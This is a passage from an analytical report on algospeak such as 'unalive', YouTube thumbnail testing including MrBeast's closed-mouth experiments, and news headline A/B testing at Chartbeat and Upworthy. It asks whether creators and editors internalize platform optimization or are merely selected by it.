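Douyin has tried to correct such beliefs. It has published explanations of which words merchants may use and a list of coded spellings it discourages. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said informally that the restrictions cover only e-commerce and that the need to write *mi* ("rice") for "money" was a rumour. He blamed unofficial "operation guides" that list forbidden words. The company also says that it can detect sensitive words after people alter them. If so, altered spellings would give no protection even where a rule exists.

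Zhao tested whether the beliefs could come from two commercial tools that creators use to check text for risky words. In a 5 per cent sample of the captions, at least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. The tools also raised about 4,000 flags on wording that creators had left alone. The creators evidently weren't just following the tools. Zhao cautiously uses the tools' explanations as a stand-in for what creators believe, and the poor match weakens that approach too.

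Zhao concludes that what creators believe about moderation matters more than what platforms moderate, and that creators keep altering words because they don't trust Douyin's assurances. They have seen others penalized, or have watched their own numbers fall without explanation. Zhao may well be right about Douyin, but the captions are not evidence that people carried a Douyin habit over to YouTube. A creator who captions a video once, to suit the strictest platform, and then uploads the same file elsewhere will appear to obey Douyin on YouTube too. Zhao accepts this explanation, which requires no lasting change in the creator. Videos that the same people made only for YouTube would be a better test.

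The soundtracks are further evidence of this. Zhao chose film recaps partly because the narrators altered their captions but not the audio. Someone who says "kill" aloud but disguises it in the caption has adapted to what they think software can read, and still uses the ordinary word.

Zhao also expected creators to be more careful when money was at stake, and looked at 498 videos in which the narrator broke off to promote a sponsor's product. Those videos had less algospeak. Allowing for caption length, the channel's usual rate and its following on Douyin, the share of altered words was 1.26 percentage points lower in a video with a sponsor's message. It was 3.11 points lower for the 189 words that creators altered most often. (One sentence in the paper describes the second figure as an increase, but the regression coefficient is negative.)

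Creators altered "most" and "first" more often in sponsored videos than in other videos the same channels posted on the same day, 3.0 per cent of the time against 2.2. That makes sense if they had the advertising law in mind. But in the sponsored videos they altered words for killing less often, 3.6 per cent against 6.5, and words for the police less than half as often. Zhao has no explanation for the lower rates. Perhaps sponsors prefer captions that are easy to read. Creators adjusted the habit to the type of video, which people do more readily with a strategy than with a reflex.

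Alteration rates also did not change much from month to month. But most of the channels dated from 2024, two years after Douyin published its best-known rebuttal, so the data cannot show whether the rebuttal changed anyone's mind.

### "Unalive" in speech and schoolwork

Written disguises like those in the Chinese captions are easy to leave behind on the platform, but "unalive" has spread further. Aleksic traces it to the animated series *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool says it to avoid saying "kill", so the word began as a joke about television censorship. TikTok creators then put it to practical use. Its Spanish counterpart is *desvivirse*, a verb that used to mean "do your utmost" and that some people now use for dying by suicide or killing.

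The best evidence for its spread comes from other platforms. In 2024 Calhoun told Yates that anyone could easily find "unalive" on Twitter with a keyword search. This shows that the word had spread beyond TikTok, but not that the people using it on Twitter had learned it on TikTok or feared a penalty.

There is much less evidence from offline life. Aleksic told Reuters that children write essays about Hamlet contemplating "unaliving" himself. The technology writer Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, reports hearing people say "he unalived himself" about a suicide. Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak* also mentions offline use, and Calhoun expected more coded words to enter everyday speech. These are attentive observers, two of them researchers or writers on language, but they give examples, not the number of essays that use the word or the share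 of pupils who wrote "kill himself" instead. A striking phrase can be memorable because it is rare. Schools that keep old essays could measure the proportion of Hamlet essays that use the word each year.

Even one genuine case of a pupil writing "unalive" in homework shows that the word can survive where no ranking system operates and where a teacher may well mark it down. It's less clear who, if anyone, has internalized the algorithm's goals. A pupil who has never posted a video may have picked up "unalive" as slang from friends, and may not know that people used it to try to avoid platform penalties. Dash recalls parents hearing their toddlers end a performance with "please like and subscribe", a phrase the children had copied without any reward from an algorithm. In such cases a behaviour outlasts its reward by passing to people who were never rewarded for it, and changing the platform's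 rules gives them no reason to stop.

### After YouTube relaxed its rules

YouTube created what looks like a natural test on 13 January 2026, when it eased its advertising rules for what it calls controversial issues. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026), videos that dramatize or cover suicide, self-harm, domestic abuse, abortion, sexual harassment or the sexual abuse of adults can now earn full advertising revenue if they are not graphic. Child abuse, child sex trafficking and eating disorders remain restricted. heise's *Suicide, abortions* listed eating disorders among the newly eligible subjects, contrary to YouTube's log, so a creator who relied on that article could have learned the wrong rule.

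The 2026 change was also small, and YouTube describes it in its log as covering dramatized content. YouTube had already extended full revenue to more non-graphic, objective discussions of controversial issues in April 2021. In September 2023 it added that discussions of abortion and adult sexual abuse could earn full revenue if they avoided graphic detail. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy*, which is separate from its advertising rules, supports creators who talk about their own depression or self-harm. Some YouTubers who said "unalive" in 2025 may therefore have been avoiding a restriction that no longer applied to videos like theirs.

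There is no good measure of whether speech changed afterwards. In October 2026, nine months after the change, Dash wrote that coded language appeared in nearly all digital media. A month earlier, in the student newspaper column *Say what?*, Grierson (2026) described algospeak as still developing on TikTok and added that the restrictions behind it may not be real. Both writers want people to stop using it, but neither counted how often it is used, and both could have made the same complaints if its use had fallen by half.

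A count that found no decline in algospeak would also be hard to interpret. YouTube had changed one rule about advertising money and TikTok had changed nothing, but many creators post the same video to both. Creators who earn no advertising revenue had nothing to gain from the new rule. Others may not have heard of it or may not have believed it, and those who kept avoiding the plain word would not find out that it was safe.

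A more informative comparison would use channels that earn advertising revenue and post only to YouTube. Researchers could count coded and plain words for suicide in their videos before and after January 2026, and do the same for eating disorders, where the restriction stayed. If creators had been using coded words because of the advertising rule, "unalive" should become less common relative to "suicide", while use of "ED", a common code for "eating disorder", should stay about the same. If neither changed, the likelier explanations would be ignorance of the change, distrust, habit or a liking for the words.

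### Humour, tact and belonging

People who use algospeak because they like the words aren't obeying a filter. Aleksic regards much algospeak as humour or protest, and told Scientific American that a lot of online expression is "a subtle resistance". Calhoun notes that coded words can show people that they belong to the same community or share a view. For instance, critics of Israel's war in Gaza write "Isnotreal" for "Israel", which expresses their opinion as well as disguising the name. Even Dash, who wants "unalive" gone, accepts that some people use softer terms for death and assault to keep an ironic distance from a painful subject.

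This is a serious objection to attributing every "unalive" to the algorithm, and it fits some cases well. People may say "he unalived himself" to be tactful, as they do with "passed away". Group identity can explain why lesbian users kept "le dollar bean", which they enjoyed and which outsiders might not understand. It explains "unalive" less well, now that so many people use it. Neither motive can explain why film narrators disguised "first", or why they hid "kill" in a caption while saying it aloud.

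People can also keep using algospeak after their motive for it changes. A teenager might first write "unalive" for fear of losing viewers, continue because friends find it funny, and later use it with a grieving classmate because it seems gentler. By then, the teenager would probably keep using the word even if convinced that no penalty exists.

Whether algospeak ever served a filter's purpose is also debatable. If a platform wanted less talk of suicide, people who say "unalive" are defying it, since they are still talking about suicide. Zhao makes this point but adds that each disguised word also reinforces the norm that the plain one is off limits. Newcomers see the disguised words everywhere and infer a rule. On this view, people who evade a platform's aim can still help enforce its rules, and even rules it never made.

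The case for tact also has a practical weakness, because disguised words can reach the people they are meant to spare. Some people use their own filters to avoid posts about suicide or assault, and Dash points out that misspellings and euphemisms get past those filters too. A person who blocks the word "suicide" will still see "unalive".

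## YouTube thumbnails and the style creators believed in

YouTube now lets creators test thumbnails, the small still images that advertise videos, whereas creators who write "unalive" have no good way to check whether the plain word would lose them viewers. For years, many creators believed that a large, astonished face brought in viewers. In 2023, one of the people who had made that style famous tested it against a milder one, and the milder one did better.

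### What a thumbnail does

A thumbnail affects a video's ranking through viewers' behavior. YouTube says its recommendation system factors in whether viewers click on a video when it is offered to them, watch it and respond well to it. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land that click-through rate captures the appeal of a thumbnail and an idea, but that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own.

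Click-through rate is the share of people shown a thumbnail who click on it. For half of all channels and videos, it is between 2 and 10 per cent, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. Creators can easily misread it because it also depends on who sees the thumbnail. Suppose YouTube shows a video to 1,000 of a channel's fans, and 10 per cent click. The next video has a better thumbnail, and 12 per cent of the fans click, so YouTube also shows it to 9,000 strangers, of whom 4 per cent click. That makes 480 clicks from 10,000 people, and the creator sees the rate fall from 10 per cent to 4.8. Changing the thumbnail on a single video doesn't solve the problem, because the new thumbnail may reach a different audience.

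### How the style spread

Creators could not upload their own thumbnails until 2012, according to The Ringer (2026). Before that, YouTube assigned each video a still, often a bad one. Once creators could choose, many put themselves in their thumbnails. Rene Ritchie, a technology commentator who now works for YouTube, recalled being shy about this at first and then noticing that people responded to a face.

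The exaggerated expressions probably came from reaction videos, in which people film themselves watching or trying something. An astonished face represents such a video fairly, since the video shows someone being astonished. But by 2018, when Joe Veix described "YouTube Face" in SFMOMA's *Your Pretty Face is Going to Sell*, the expression was also being used to advertise a lesson on driving with a manual gearbox. Veix supposes that one user found that a catchy picture earned more clicks, another found that a face earned still more, and everyone then adopted stronger expressions to get more views. This is a guess, but it fits what reporters saw. During the fidget-spinner craze, VICE's *Inside the Strange World of YouTube Thumbnails* found one thumbnail after another with an overexcited person, a spinner and a brightly coloured background. Guides taught people to make such thumbnails, and artists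 sold them.

The full formula was a large face, a strong expression, a few words and high contrast. Much of it is practical, because viewers often see thumbnails at a very small size. Chucky Appleby had this in mind in 2019, when he began making thumbnails for Jimmy Donaldson, who posts as MrBeast. Appleby added colour and contrast and enlarged Donaldson's face, partly so that people who had enjoyed one video would recognize the next. The channel grew from about 14 million subscribers to 112 million by November 2022, and other creators copied the faces. The YouTuber Orr Piamenta asked The Ringer what could seem safer than copying the biggest YouTuber in the world. But Donaldson's videos had also changed, from stunts such as counting to 100,000 to enormous contests, so the faces may have contributed little to the growth.

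### How YouTube tests thumbnails

YouTube announced a testing tool in 2023 and began releasing it widely in June 2024. It started trying the tool on titles with a small percentage of creators in July 2025, Tubefilter reported, and extended it that December. YouTube (2024) and the current help page, YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, describe a test as follows:

1. The creator uploads up to three thumbnails, titles or combinations of the two for one video.
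2. YouTube randomly splits viewers into groups of about the same size and shows each group one version. A viewer who comes across the video again on the same account sees the same version.
3. YouTube compares how much time the groups spend watching the video.
4. The test stops when one version has a significantly larger share of the watch time, or after two weeks.
5. YouTube shows the winner to everyone. If there is no clear winner, it shows the version that the creator uploaded first. The creator can overrule either result.

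YouTube uses watch time because it depends both on how many people click and on how long they stay. In this invented example, the version with more clicks loses:

| Version | People shown it | Clicks | Average viewing time | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 10,000 | 600 | 4 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Closed mouth | 10,000 | 500 | 5.5 minutes | 2,750 minutes |

The open-mouth thumbnail gets a fifth more clicks than the closed-mouth one but only 47 per cent as much watch time. The closed-mouth thumbnail would still produce more watch time as long as its viewers stayed for more than 4.8 minutes on average.

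The extra clicks alone cannot cause this loss. If the same 500 people would click on either picture and watch for 5.5 minutes, another 100 viewers could only add to the total watch time, even if they all left within seconds. The open-mouth picture can lower the total only if it also makes some people watch less than they otherwise would, or puts off some who would have clicked on the closed-mouth picture.

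Ritchie, writing for YouTube, says the tool "helps build good habits" and encourages creators to apply what they learn from one test to later videos. But mostly large channels learn from it, because a test on a video with few viewers is less likely to produce a clear winner. Owners of small channels still have to guess or copy someone whose tests they haven't seen.

A platform can also choose thumbnails for creators. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system in which a model generates a few candidate thumbnails when someone uploads a video. A multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and increasingly favours those that do well, then decides which to show. Creators don't have to learn which thumbnails work, so they should have few thumbnail habits to keep if such a system is switched off.

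### MrBeast closes his mouth

Donaldson was one of the few creators with early access to YouTube's tool. On 6 September 2023 he posted on X that he had closed his mouth in all his thumbnails and that "the watch time went up on every video". His screenshot showed a "winner" badge beside each closed-mouth picture but no figures, as John noted in *Are 'shocked face' YouTube thumbnails finally over?* Donaldson added, in a post quoted by Inc. Arabia, that his mouth "would have closed years ago" if the tool had been available to him.

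Appleby gave more detail in a podcast interview that YouTube (2024) released in March. According to Social Media Today's summary, Donaldson had wanted to try a closed mouth and Appleby had argued for keeping it open. They tested about 30 videos, and the closed mouth won every time by a small margin. If the two expressions were equally good, the closed mouth would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 30 independent tests in a row. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation if Appleby's count is complete. But neither man published the margins, and all the tests were on one channel with an unusually large audience.

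It isn't clear why the closed mouth won. The technology reviewer MKBHD suggested, in a reply quoted by Sportskeeda, that open mouths get more clicks but leave slightly more people feeling tricked, and those people stop watching sooner. This is possible, but YouTube's tool reports only watch time, so the closed mouth may have won more clicks too.

The tests also don't support Donaldson's claim that he should have changed years earlier. By 2023 his viewers had seen the open mouth on video after video, and so many other channels had copied it that it no longer stood out. Appleby told The Ringer that the expression was fine at first but that people got sick of it. Thumbnails compete with the others on the screen, so a style can lose its value just by spreading. Ritchie makes the same point about colour, saying that orange may stand out until everyone uses it.

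Appleby's account is that creators kept using the style after it had stopped being useful, whereas Donaldson's is that it never served the objective well. YouTube had moved towards watch time in 2012, before the style took hold, so the objective had not changed recently. Donaldson's channel reportedly spent around $10,000 on each thumbnail, yet it kept using the less effective facial expression until it could compare the two expressions directly.

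Donaldson then stopped using the open mouth in his thumbnails, so he had not internalized it in this report's sense. He had used it because he thought it worked. He said that many other creators began closing their mouths after he did, though nobody seems to have counted them. Few creators could use YouTube's tool before June 2024, so those who switched early were probably copying his new style, much as others had copied the old one.

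The tests also left most of the formula unchanged. John observed that the winning pictures still had big, goofy grins. A test compares only the versions a creator uploads, so someone who uploads three expressions learns nothing about how a thumbnail with no face would perform. Derek Muller, whose science channel Veritasium has 20 million subscribers, told The Ringer that the channel's own research had not found faces to be very important. YouTube's *Thumbnail & title tips* still offers "a shocked face" as an example of what might appeal to casual viewers. That may be good advice for some channels, but it means newcomers can learn the old expression from YouTube itself.

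### What counts of thumbnails can show

A study of thumbnails over many years could show whether open mouths became rarer after Donaldson's tests, but the published research is about other questions. *Organic Reach on YouTube* (2021) used 50,000 thumbnails from about 1,000 influencers to investigate what makes people click. For *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (2024), Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues studied 2,880 thumbnails that YouTube recommended in January 2022 after searches popular with children, such as "Minecraft" and "MrBeast". They judged 79.1 per cent to be visually loud, with features such as bright colours, large lettering or big faces with extreme expressions, and found drama or intrigue in 91.5 per cent. They had considered always clicking on the most eye-catching thumbnail, but so many were eye-catching that they could not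 devise a reliable rule for choosing one.

These figures are for one month and mostly for entertainment that appeals to children. The categories are also broad, since a deliberately confusing picture and a shocked face both count as intrigue. There is a gap in the research partly because outsiders have lacked the basic records of channels and audiences needed to study how a change to YouTube's algorithm affected what creators made (*TubeCensus*, 2026). The paper's new dataset uses web pages saved by the Internet Archive to trace channels and their subscriber counts over two decades, but someone would still have to collect and classify the thumbnails.

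The more recent counts come from companies that sell tools to creators and have an interest in giving them advice. One of them, Eden, sampled videos published between August 2025 and August 2026 for *What makes a good YouTube thumbnail?* The study compared 1,486 thumbnails from "breakout" videos, which did at least twice as well as their channel's usual video, with 1,474 from videos that did no better than usual.

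| Feature | Breakout videos | Underperforming videos |
|---|---|---|
| Any human face | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Shocked expression | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Smile | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| Neutral or serious expression | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Any text | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| Four to six words of text | 30.6% | 26.5% |

Eden treats gaps below about 2.5 percentage points as noise. That is a little lenient for a feature found on about half of thumbnails, where chance can easily produce a gap of 3 points. The figures give creators no clear reason to copy either Donaldson's old expression or his new smile. Brightness, contrast and saturation were also nearly the same in both groups.

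Another company, vidIQ, examined only successful videos. Its *YouTube Thumbnail Study* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of 500 breakout thumbnails had a face and 5 per cent had an exaggerated expression. Less successful videos might have had these features just as often, so the percentages cannot show whether either one helped. The company notes that faces were more common among its top 50 videos, at 80 per cent, but that is only five or six more faces than the overall rate would predict. According to Search Engine Journal's *Do Faces Help YouTube Thumbnails?*, vidIQ has also suggested that little-known creators can raise their click-through rates by taking their faces out. The same article describes a 1of10 Media dataset of more than 300,000 viral videos, in which thumbnails with and without faces performed about equally well overall, though results differed by subject and channel size.

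Shocked faces are less common in these counts than their reputation suggests. They may have declined since 2023, or they may never have been as common as they seemed. In Eden's data, they appeared on 11.7 per cent of breakout thumbnails from channels with more than 100,000 subscribers and 5.6 per cent of those from smaller channels, so viewers may have noticed them mainly because large channels used them.

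Faces have the opposite problem, because this kind of comparison can't measure the value of a feature that nearly everyone uses. Suppose a channel's videos would typically get 1,000 views without a face in the thumbnail and 1,500 with one. If the host appears in every thumbnail, the channel's usual figure is 1,500, and a breakout needs 3,000. Faces then appear in 100% of both the successes and the failures, even though they have raised the channel's views by half. The percentages would be the same if faces had cut the usual figure to 700. Comparing this channel with one that never shows faces wouldn't settle the matter either, since the second might cover a different subject, such as landscapes or video games.

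Random tests avoid this problem if creators include a version without a face. YouTube could pool the results from thousands of channels to estimate how much watch time a face adds. But this would measure only the effect of one creator dropping the face while most others keep it. The effect could be quite different if all creators dropped it together, because none of them would be competing with a screen full of faces.

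## Headline testing, what it selects and what editors learn

Newsrooms were testing headlines on live readers long before YouTube let creators test thumbnails. Nieman Lab's *How The Huffington Post uses real-time testing to write better headlines* (2009) described the practice at one of the most popular news sites of the time. Creators write algospeak such as "unalive" themselves, whereas a test can choose a headline for an editor. A site's headlines can therefore change a great deal while the people who write them go on writing as before.

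### How a headline test works

*Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) describes the usual procedure. A writer or editor enters several headlines for one story, often two to five. Each visitor to the homepage sees one of them, and the system counts clicks until one headline is clearly ahead. Some systems then show the winner to everyone, while others report the result and let the staff choose.

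A clear result takes a lot of readers. Suppose 1.0 per cent of readers would click on one headline and 1.45 per cent on another. An editor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and will accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when two headlines are equally good. The number of readers needed for each headline is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The formula gives about 9,400 readers per headline. If the better headline had a click-through rate of only 1.1 per cent, the editor would need about 163,000 readers per headline. Hagar and Diakopoulos found that some smaller sites had given up testing because they could not get meaningful results.

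A test of this kind also shows half its readers the worse headline until it ends. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, point out that this matters more for news than for most products, since an article typically goes stale within a day or two. An adaptive test reduces this problem by showing more readers the leading headline while the test is still running, much as a multi-armed bandit does with thumbnails. The analytics company Chartbeat sells a tool that works this way.

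In the example above, a fixed test on 18,800 readers would produce about 230 clicks. An adaptive test that showed the better headline to three quarters of them would produce about 251. But a good headline with an unlucky start may get too few readers to recover, especially on a small site. The system also collects less data on the headlines it drops, so editors learn less about why those headlines failed.

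### Selection without learning

At a hypothetical newspaper, writers draft a plain headline for every story and then a teasing alternative. Before the paper starts testing headlines, it always publishes the first draft. Once it starts, the teasing headline wins 65 per cent of the tests, so the share of published headlines that tease rises from zero to 65 per cent, although the writers work exactly as before. If the paper stops testing and goes back to publishing first drafts, the share immediately returns to zero.

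If the writers have learned from the results and 40 per cent of their first drafts now tease, each test still pairs a teasing headline with a plain one. The teasing headline therefore still wins 65 per cent of the time.

| | First drafts that tease | Published headlines that tease during testing | Published headlines that tease after testing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers have not changed | 0% | 65% | 0% |
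| Writers have learned | 40% | 65% | 40% |

Someone who saw only the published headlines could not tell these two newsrooms apart until testing stopped. To tell them apart earlier, they would have to read the first drafts.

Selection alone can change a newsroom's homepage a lot, even if its writers never look at the test results, particularly when there are many headlines to choose from. Poynter reported an early Chartbeat analysis of 10,000 tests in which the winner of a two-way test did about 25 per cent better. Publishers who tried six headlines got a winner that did 2.6 times as well as the average of the six. Some of that gain was probably luck, because with more headlines, one of them is more likely to do well by chance.

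Even if writers' first drafts changed, that would not prove they had internalized the goal of getting clicks. A newspaper that stops testing headlines usually keeps counting clicks, so its writers still have a reason to seek them. But writers who learned nothing from the tests would have no lessons to apply in a job where nobody counts clicks.

### What newsroom staff say they learn

Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people in the summer of 2018, nine from publishers and one from a company that supplied testing tools. Several described headline testing as a way to teach. One said the process was as much about "training junior writers to have stronger angles" as about data, and that seeing which headlines succeed or fail "helps train a whole newsroom over time".

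Newsrooms learned rules from the tests. Interviewees recommended putting striking quotes and numbers in headlines, starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why", and naming important people and organizations. No newsroom's rules contradicted another's, and the rules stayed the same once a newsroom had worked them out. Newsrooms therefore learned less and less from further tests, and several had become choosier about when to test. One ran only tests that could help answer long-term questions, such as how straightforward a headline should be.

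If this account is right, these newsrooms partly removed the optimizer themselves and kept the style they had learned from it, so selection can't be the whole explanation. But Hagar and Diakopoulos studied what people said rather than the headlines they wrote, and all these newsrooms still wanted more traffic.

Writers sometimes learn the rules from arguments with colleagues rather than from test results. Most of the interviewees worked in jobs such as audience development, and they used test data to win arguments with editors and reporters. One said that if data show people clicking on puppies more than on babies, a story about both should have a picture of a puppy, and called the data an "objective third party" in the discussion. This person's newsroom had no formal testing system at the time, so such rules may spread even in newsrooms that don't run tests. A reporter who gives way in such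 an argument has complied with the rule, but may or may not follow it when the audience team is absent.

Some other reporters told one interviewee that they deliberately wrote clickbait to win the tests, because a winning headline got more views in the site's feed. This is a tactic for influencing the system, like giving a thumbs-up to a song one hates, and reporters have no reason to use it once the tests stop. Eight of the ten interviewees said they disliked clickbait and described it as a trend that publishers had moved away from after readers objected.

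These interviews are good evidence about how newsrooms use tests, but weaker evidence that writers change. Most of the interviewees run the tests and explain the results to their colleagues, so they had reason to think those colleagues were learning. The colleagues' first drafts would be better evidence of whether they were.

### Chartbeat's unchanged figures

Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* uses data from more than a million tests to examine whether editors eventually learn enough to stop testing, as the company's customers had asked. When a site first uses the tool, a headline other than the original wins about 65 per cent of tests, and the average winner brings a lift of roughly 45 per cent, and both figures are the same two years later.

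If editors had become better at writing originals, and their alternatives had stayed as they were, the originals should have started to win more often. The figures fit two explanations. The more obvious is that the gains came entirely from selection and the editors learned nothing. The other, which Chartbeat prefers, is that editors improve at writing both originals and alternatives. Suppose a typical original starts with a click-through rate of 1.0 per cent and its best alternative with 1.45. If practice raises them to 1.2 and 1.74, the lift is still 45 per cent, although the editor now writes catchier originals.

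The test results suggest that editors had not learned to pick their own winners. In a large sample of Chartbeat's tests, 74 per cent compared two headlines and 18 per cent compared three. If every headline in a test had the same chance, one other than the original would win about 55 per cent of the time, because there is often more than one alternative. The actual figure is 65 per cent, so the originals do somewhat worse than chance. An editor who could tell which headline would win would presumably enter it as the original, and after two years there is no sign of this. However, the original may not always be the editor's favourite, since it could be a headline written for print or for search engines.

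The averages may also hide some learning. The number of people running tests at a typical site grew by about 44 per cent in the first year and another 49 per cent in the second, so by the end more than half were newcomers. Their results could offset any progress by more experienced colleagues. Newsrooms that decided they had learned enough and stopped testing, as some of Hagar and Diakopoulos's interviewees were beginning to do, would drop out of the two-year figures. Chartbeat also has a commercial interest in finding that its tool stays valuable.

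The gap had not closed by 2025 either. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* reports an average lift in click-through rate of 50 per cent for winning headlines written without AI in the first half of that year, and 55 per cent for those written with it. When software supplies the alternatives, the lift is even weaker evidence of whether editors are learning.

Chartbeat could settle whether editors learn from headline tests by comparing their headlines against a fixed standard. Writers who never see test results could supply one extra headline for each story. If the editors' original headlines beat these more often over the months, the editors would be learning.

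### How much a result can teach

Even attentive editors may learn little from headline tests, because winners are hard to predict. Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, started with just over a million Chartbeat tests from 2015 to 2020 and kept 140,918 English-language tests with a clear winner. They trained a model on three quarters of these, and it correctly predicted the winner in 57 per cent of the rest.

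They also looked at 4,698 cases in which publishers repeated a test with exactly the same headlines, sometimes on a sister site. These repeats give a rough upper limit on how accurately any method can predict results from the words alone.

| Headlines in the test | Chance of guessing the winner | Model's success rate | Repeats with the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 59% |
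| 4 | 25% | 40% | 56% |

When publishers repeated a two-headline test, they got a different winner about a quarter of the time. The news had changed, the readers were different, or the first result had been luck. An editor who draws a lesson about wording from one result will often be explaining a difference that the wording did not cause.

In tests with a clear winner, which tend to have bigger gaps, the median winner had a click-through rate 23 per cent above the average for its test, or about 60 per cent above the loser in a two-headline test. But general features of style explained very little of the difference between headlines. Shorter headlines did slightly better, as did negative ones, and the only individual words that improved the model were "here" and "this". None of these features had a correlation with success much above 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

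Headline tests are therefore worth running but hard to learn from. Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms to keep testing because they found no rules that work in general. In the earlier interviews, however, newsroom staff were so confident of their rules that they tested less. The researchers warn that newsrooms may spread ineffective styles by treating test results as an objective record of what readers want.

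Untrained intuition is no better. Ye and colleagues showed students pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click-through rates and asked which was catchier. In surveys of 202 and 339 students, they chose the more successful headline 45 and 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Students who read the news every day did no better. But these students had never seen a test result, so we can't infer from the surveys how an editor would do after watching several hundred tests. A language model trained on Upworthy's past tests did better than chance, so the results contain something that can be learned.

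### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", tested nearly everything it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, released the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, which involved more than 538 million showings of a headline and picture. One of the tests, which Ye and colleagues reproduce, was for a story about fracking:

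| Headline | Click-through rate | Clicks | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 0.56% | 15 | 2,675 |
| "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" | 0.72% | 19 | 2,639 |
| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And…" | 1.24% | 34 | 2,734 |

The third headline, which also promised catastrophe, got more than twice as many clicks as the first. An editor might conclude that readers like celebrities, the word "why", disasters, or long headlines. The third headline's lead over the second could also be chance, since two equally good headlines would differ by this much about one time in twenty.

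Upworthy's editors had no good way to allow for such uncertainty. They didn't work out in advance how many readers a test needed, and stopped each one when they felt they had seen enough. The average headline package in the archive had 3,569 readers and a click-through rate of 1.52 per cent. At those averages, a test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a better rival only if the rival's click-through rate was about 60 per cent higher. The editors' dashboard displayed a "significance" figure, but it compared each headline with earlier ones shown on the same pages instead of with its current rivals, and engineers kept changing the formula. Editors also sometimes overruled the winner, so Upworthy's famous style partly reflected their own taste.

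Researchers can find patterns across thousands of headline tests that no editor could see in a single test. Matias (2024) summarizes two such studies. In the first, of 24,333 pairs of headlines, longer headlines got more clicks. Negative emotion words and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they" also increased clicks, while "we" reduced them. In the second, of 22,743 tests, negative words also raised clicks, and positive words lowered them.

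Matias wrote that summary because the archive turned out to have a fault. Another researcher had noticed that in some tests the headlines had suspiciously unequal numbers of readers. The most likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the cache seems to have shown everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. If one headline ran in the morning and another in the evening, a difference in clicks could come from different readers rather than different wording. The problem may affect about 22 per cent of the tests. Matias and his colleagues alerted seven research teams, who repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and found no material change.

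That is reassuring about averages over many thousands of tests, but less so about what Upworthy's editors learned, since they acted on results one by one. The faulty period also coincided with the company's rise. By the end of 2013, people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, and many publishers adopted similar headlines. In March 2015, co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "we kind of broke the internet last year". Publishers who copied Upworthy's headlines could not know which had won a sound test, which had won a faulty one and which an editor had simply preferred.

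Even a sound result can go out of date. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, sorted Upworthy headlines into 50 groups with similar meanings, leaving out the faulty months. The click-through rate of a typical group moved by about 15 per cent from one month to the next. They also tried to forecast how the gap between two groups would change during 2014. One of their methods followed the real changes closely for one pair, but for another its forecasts tended to rise when the real gap fell. An editor relying on memories of the previous winter's tests, without statistical methods, would have had the same problem.

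The archive could help separate selection from learning, because it includes the headlines that lost and 78,232 packages that Upworthy never tested. Researchers could count negative words and pronouns in everything the writers drafted, month by month. If these words became more common among winners but not among drafts, selection would be the better explanation. A rise among the drafts would suggest learning, although managers' instructions could have the same effect. The comparison would miss whatever the writers had learned before the records begin in January 2013.

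### Forty million headlines

Headlines have changed at many outlets besides Upworthy. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million headlines. About 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia over two decades, and the rest came from news sites in 20 countries since 2010. For comparison, the study used Upworthy's headlines as an example of clickbait and scientific paper titles as an example of the opposite.

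News headlines became more like Upworthy's. They grew longer, by about a quarter of a word each year, and more negative. They also became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun, or a word such as "why" or "what". In 2000, roughly half of New York Times headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but that form became much less common. The overall trends were similar in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, in more and less reliable ones, and in different sections of The New York Times.

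The data cannot show whether these trends come from two decades of editors learning what gets clicks, because the only explanatory variable is the year of publication, and much besides testing changed over those years. Online headlines no longer had to fit the width of a printed column, social media put articles from rival papers side by side, and written language in general may have become more conversational. The features also depend on one another. A longer headline has more room for a pronoun, but a writer who wants a full sentence with a pronoun also needs more words. Nickl and colleagues therefore did not adjust the other trends for length, because doing so could have produced misleading results.

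The study also covers only published headlines, so it has the same problem as the imaginary newspaper above. Tests could have produced the new style by selecting it, day after day, from drafts that hardly changed. It would help to know when each outlet started testing. If headlines at The Guardian, for example, began to lengthen years before anyone there ran a test, testing could not have started the trend.

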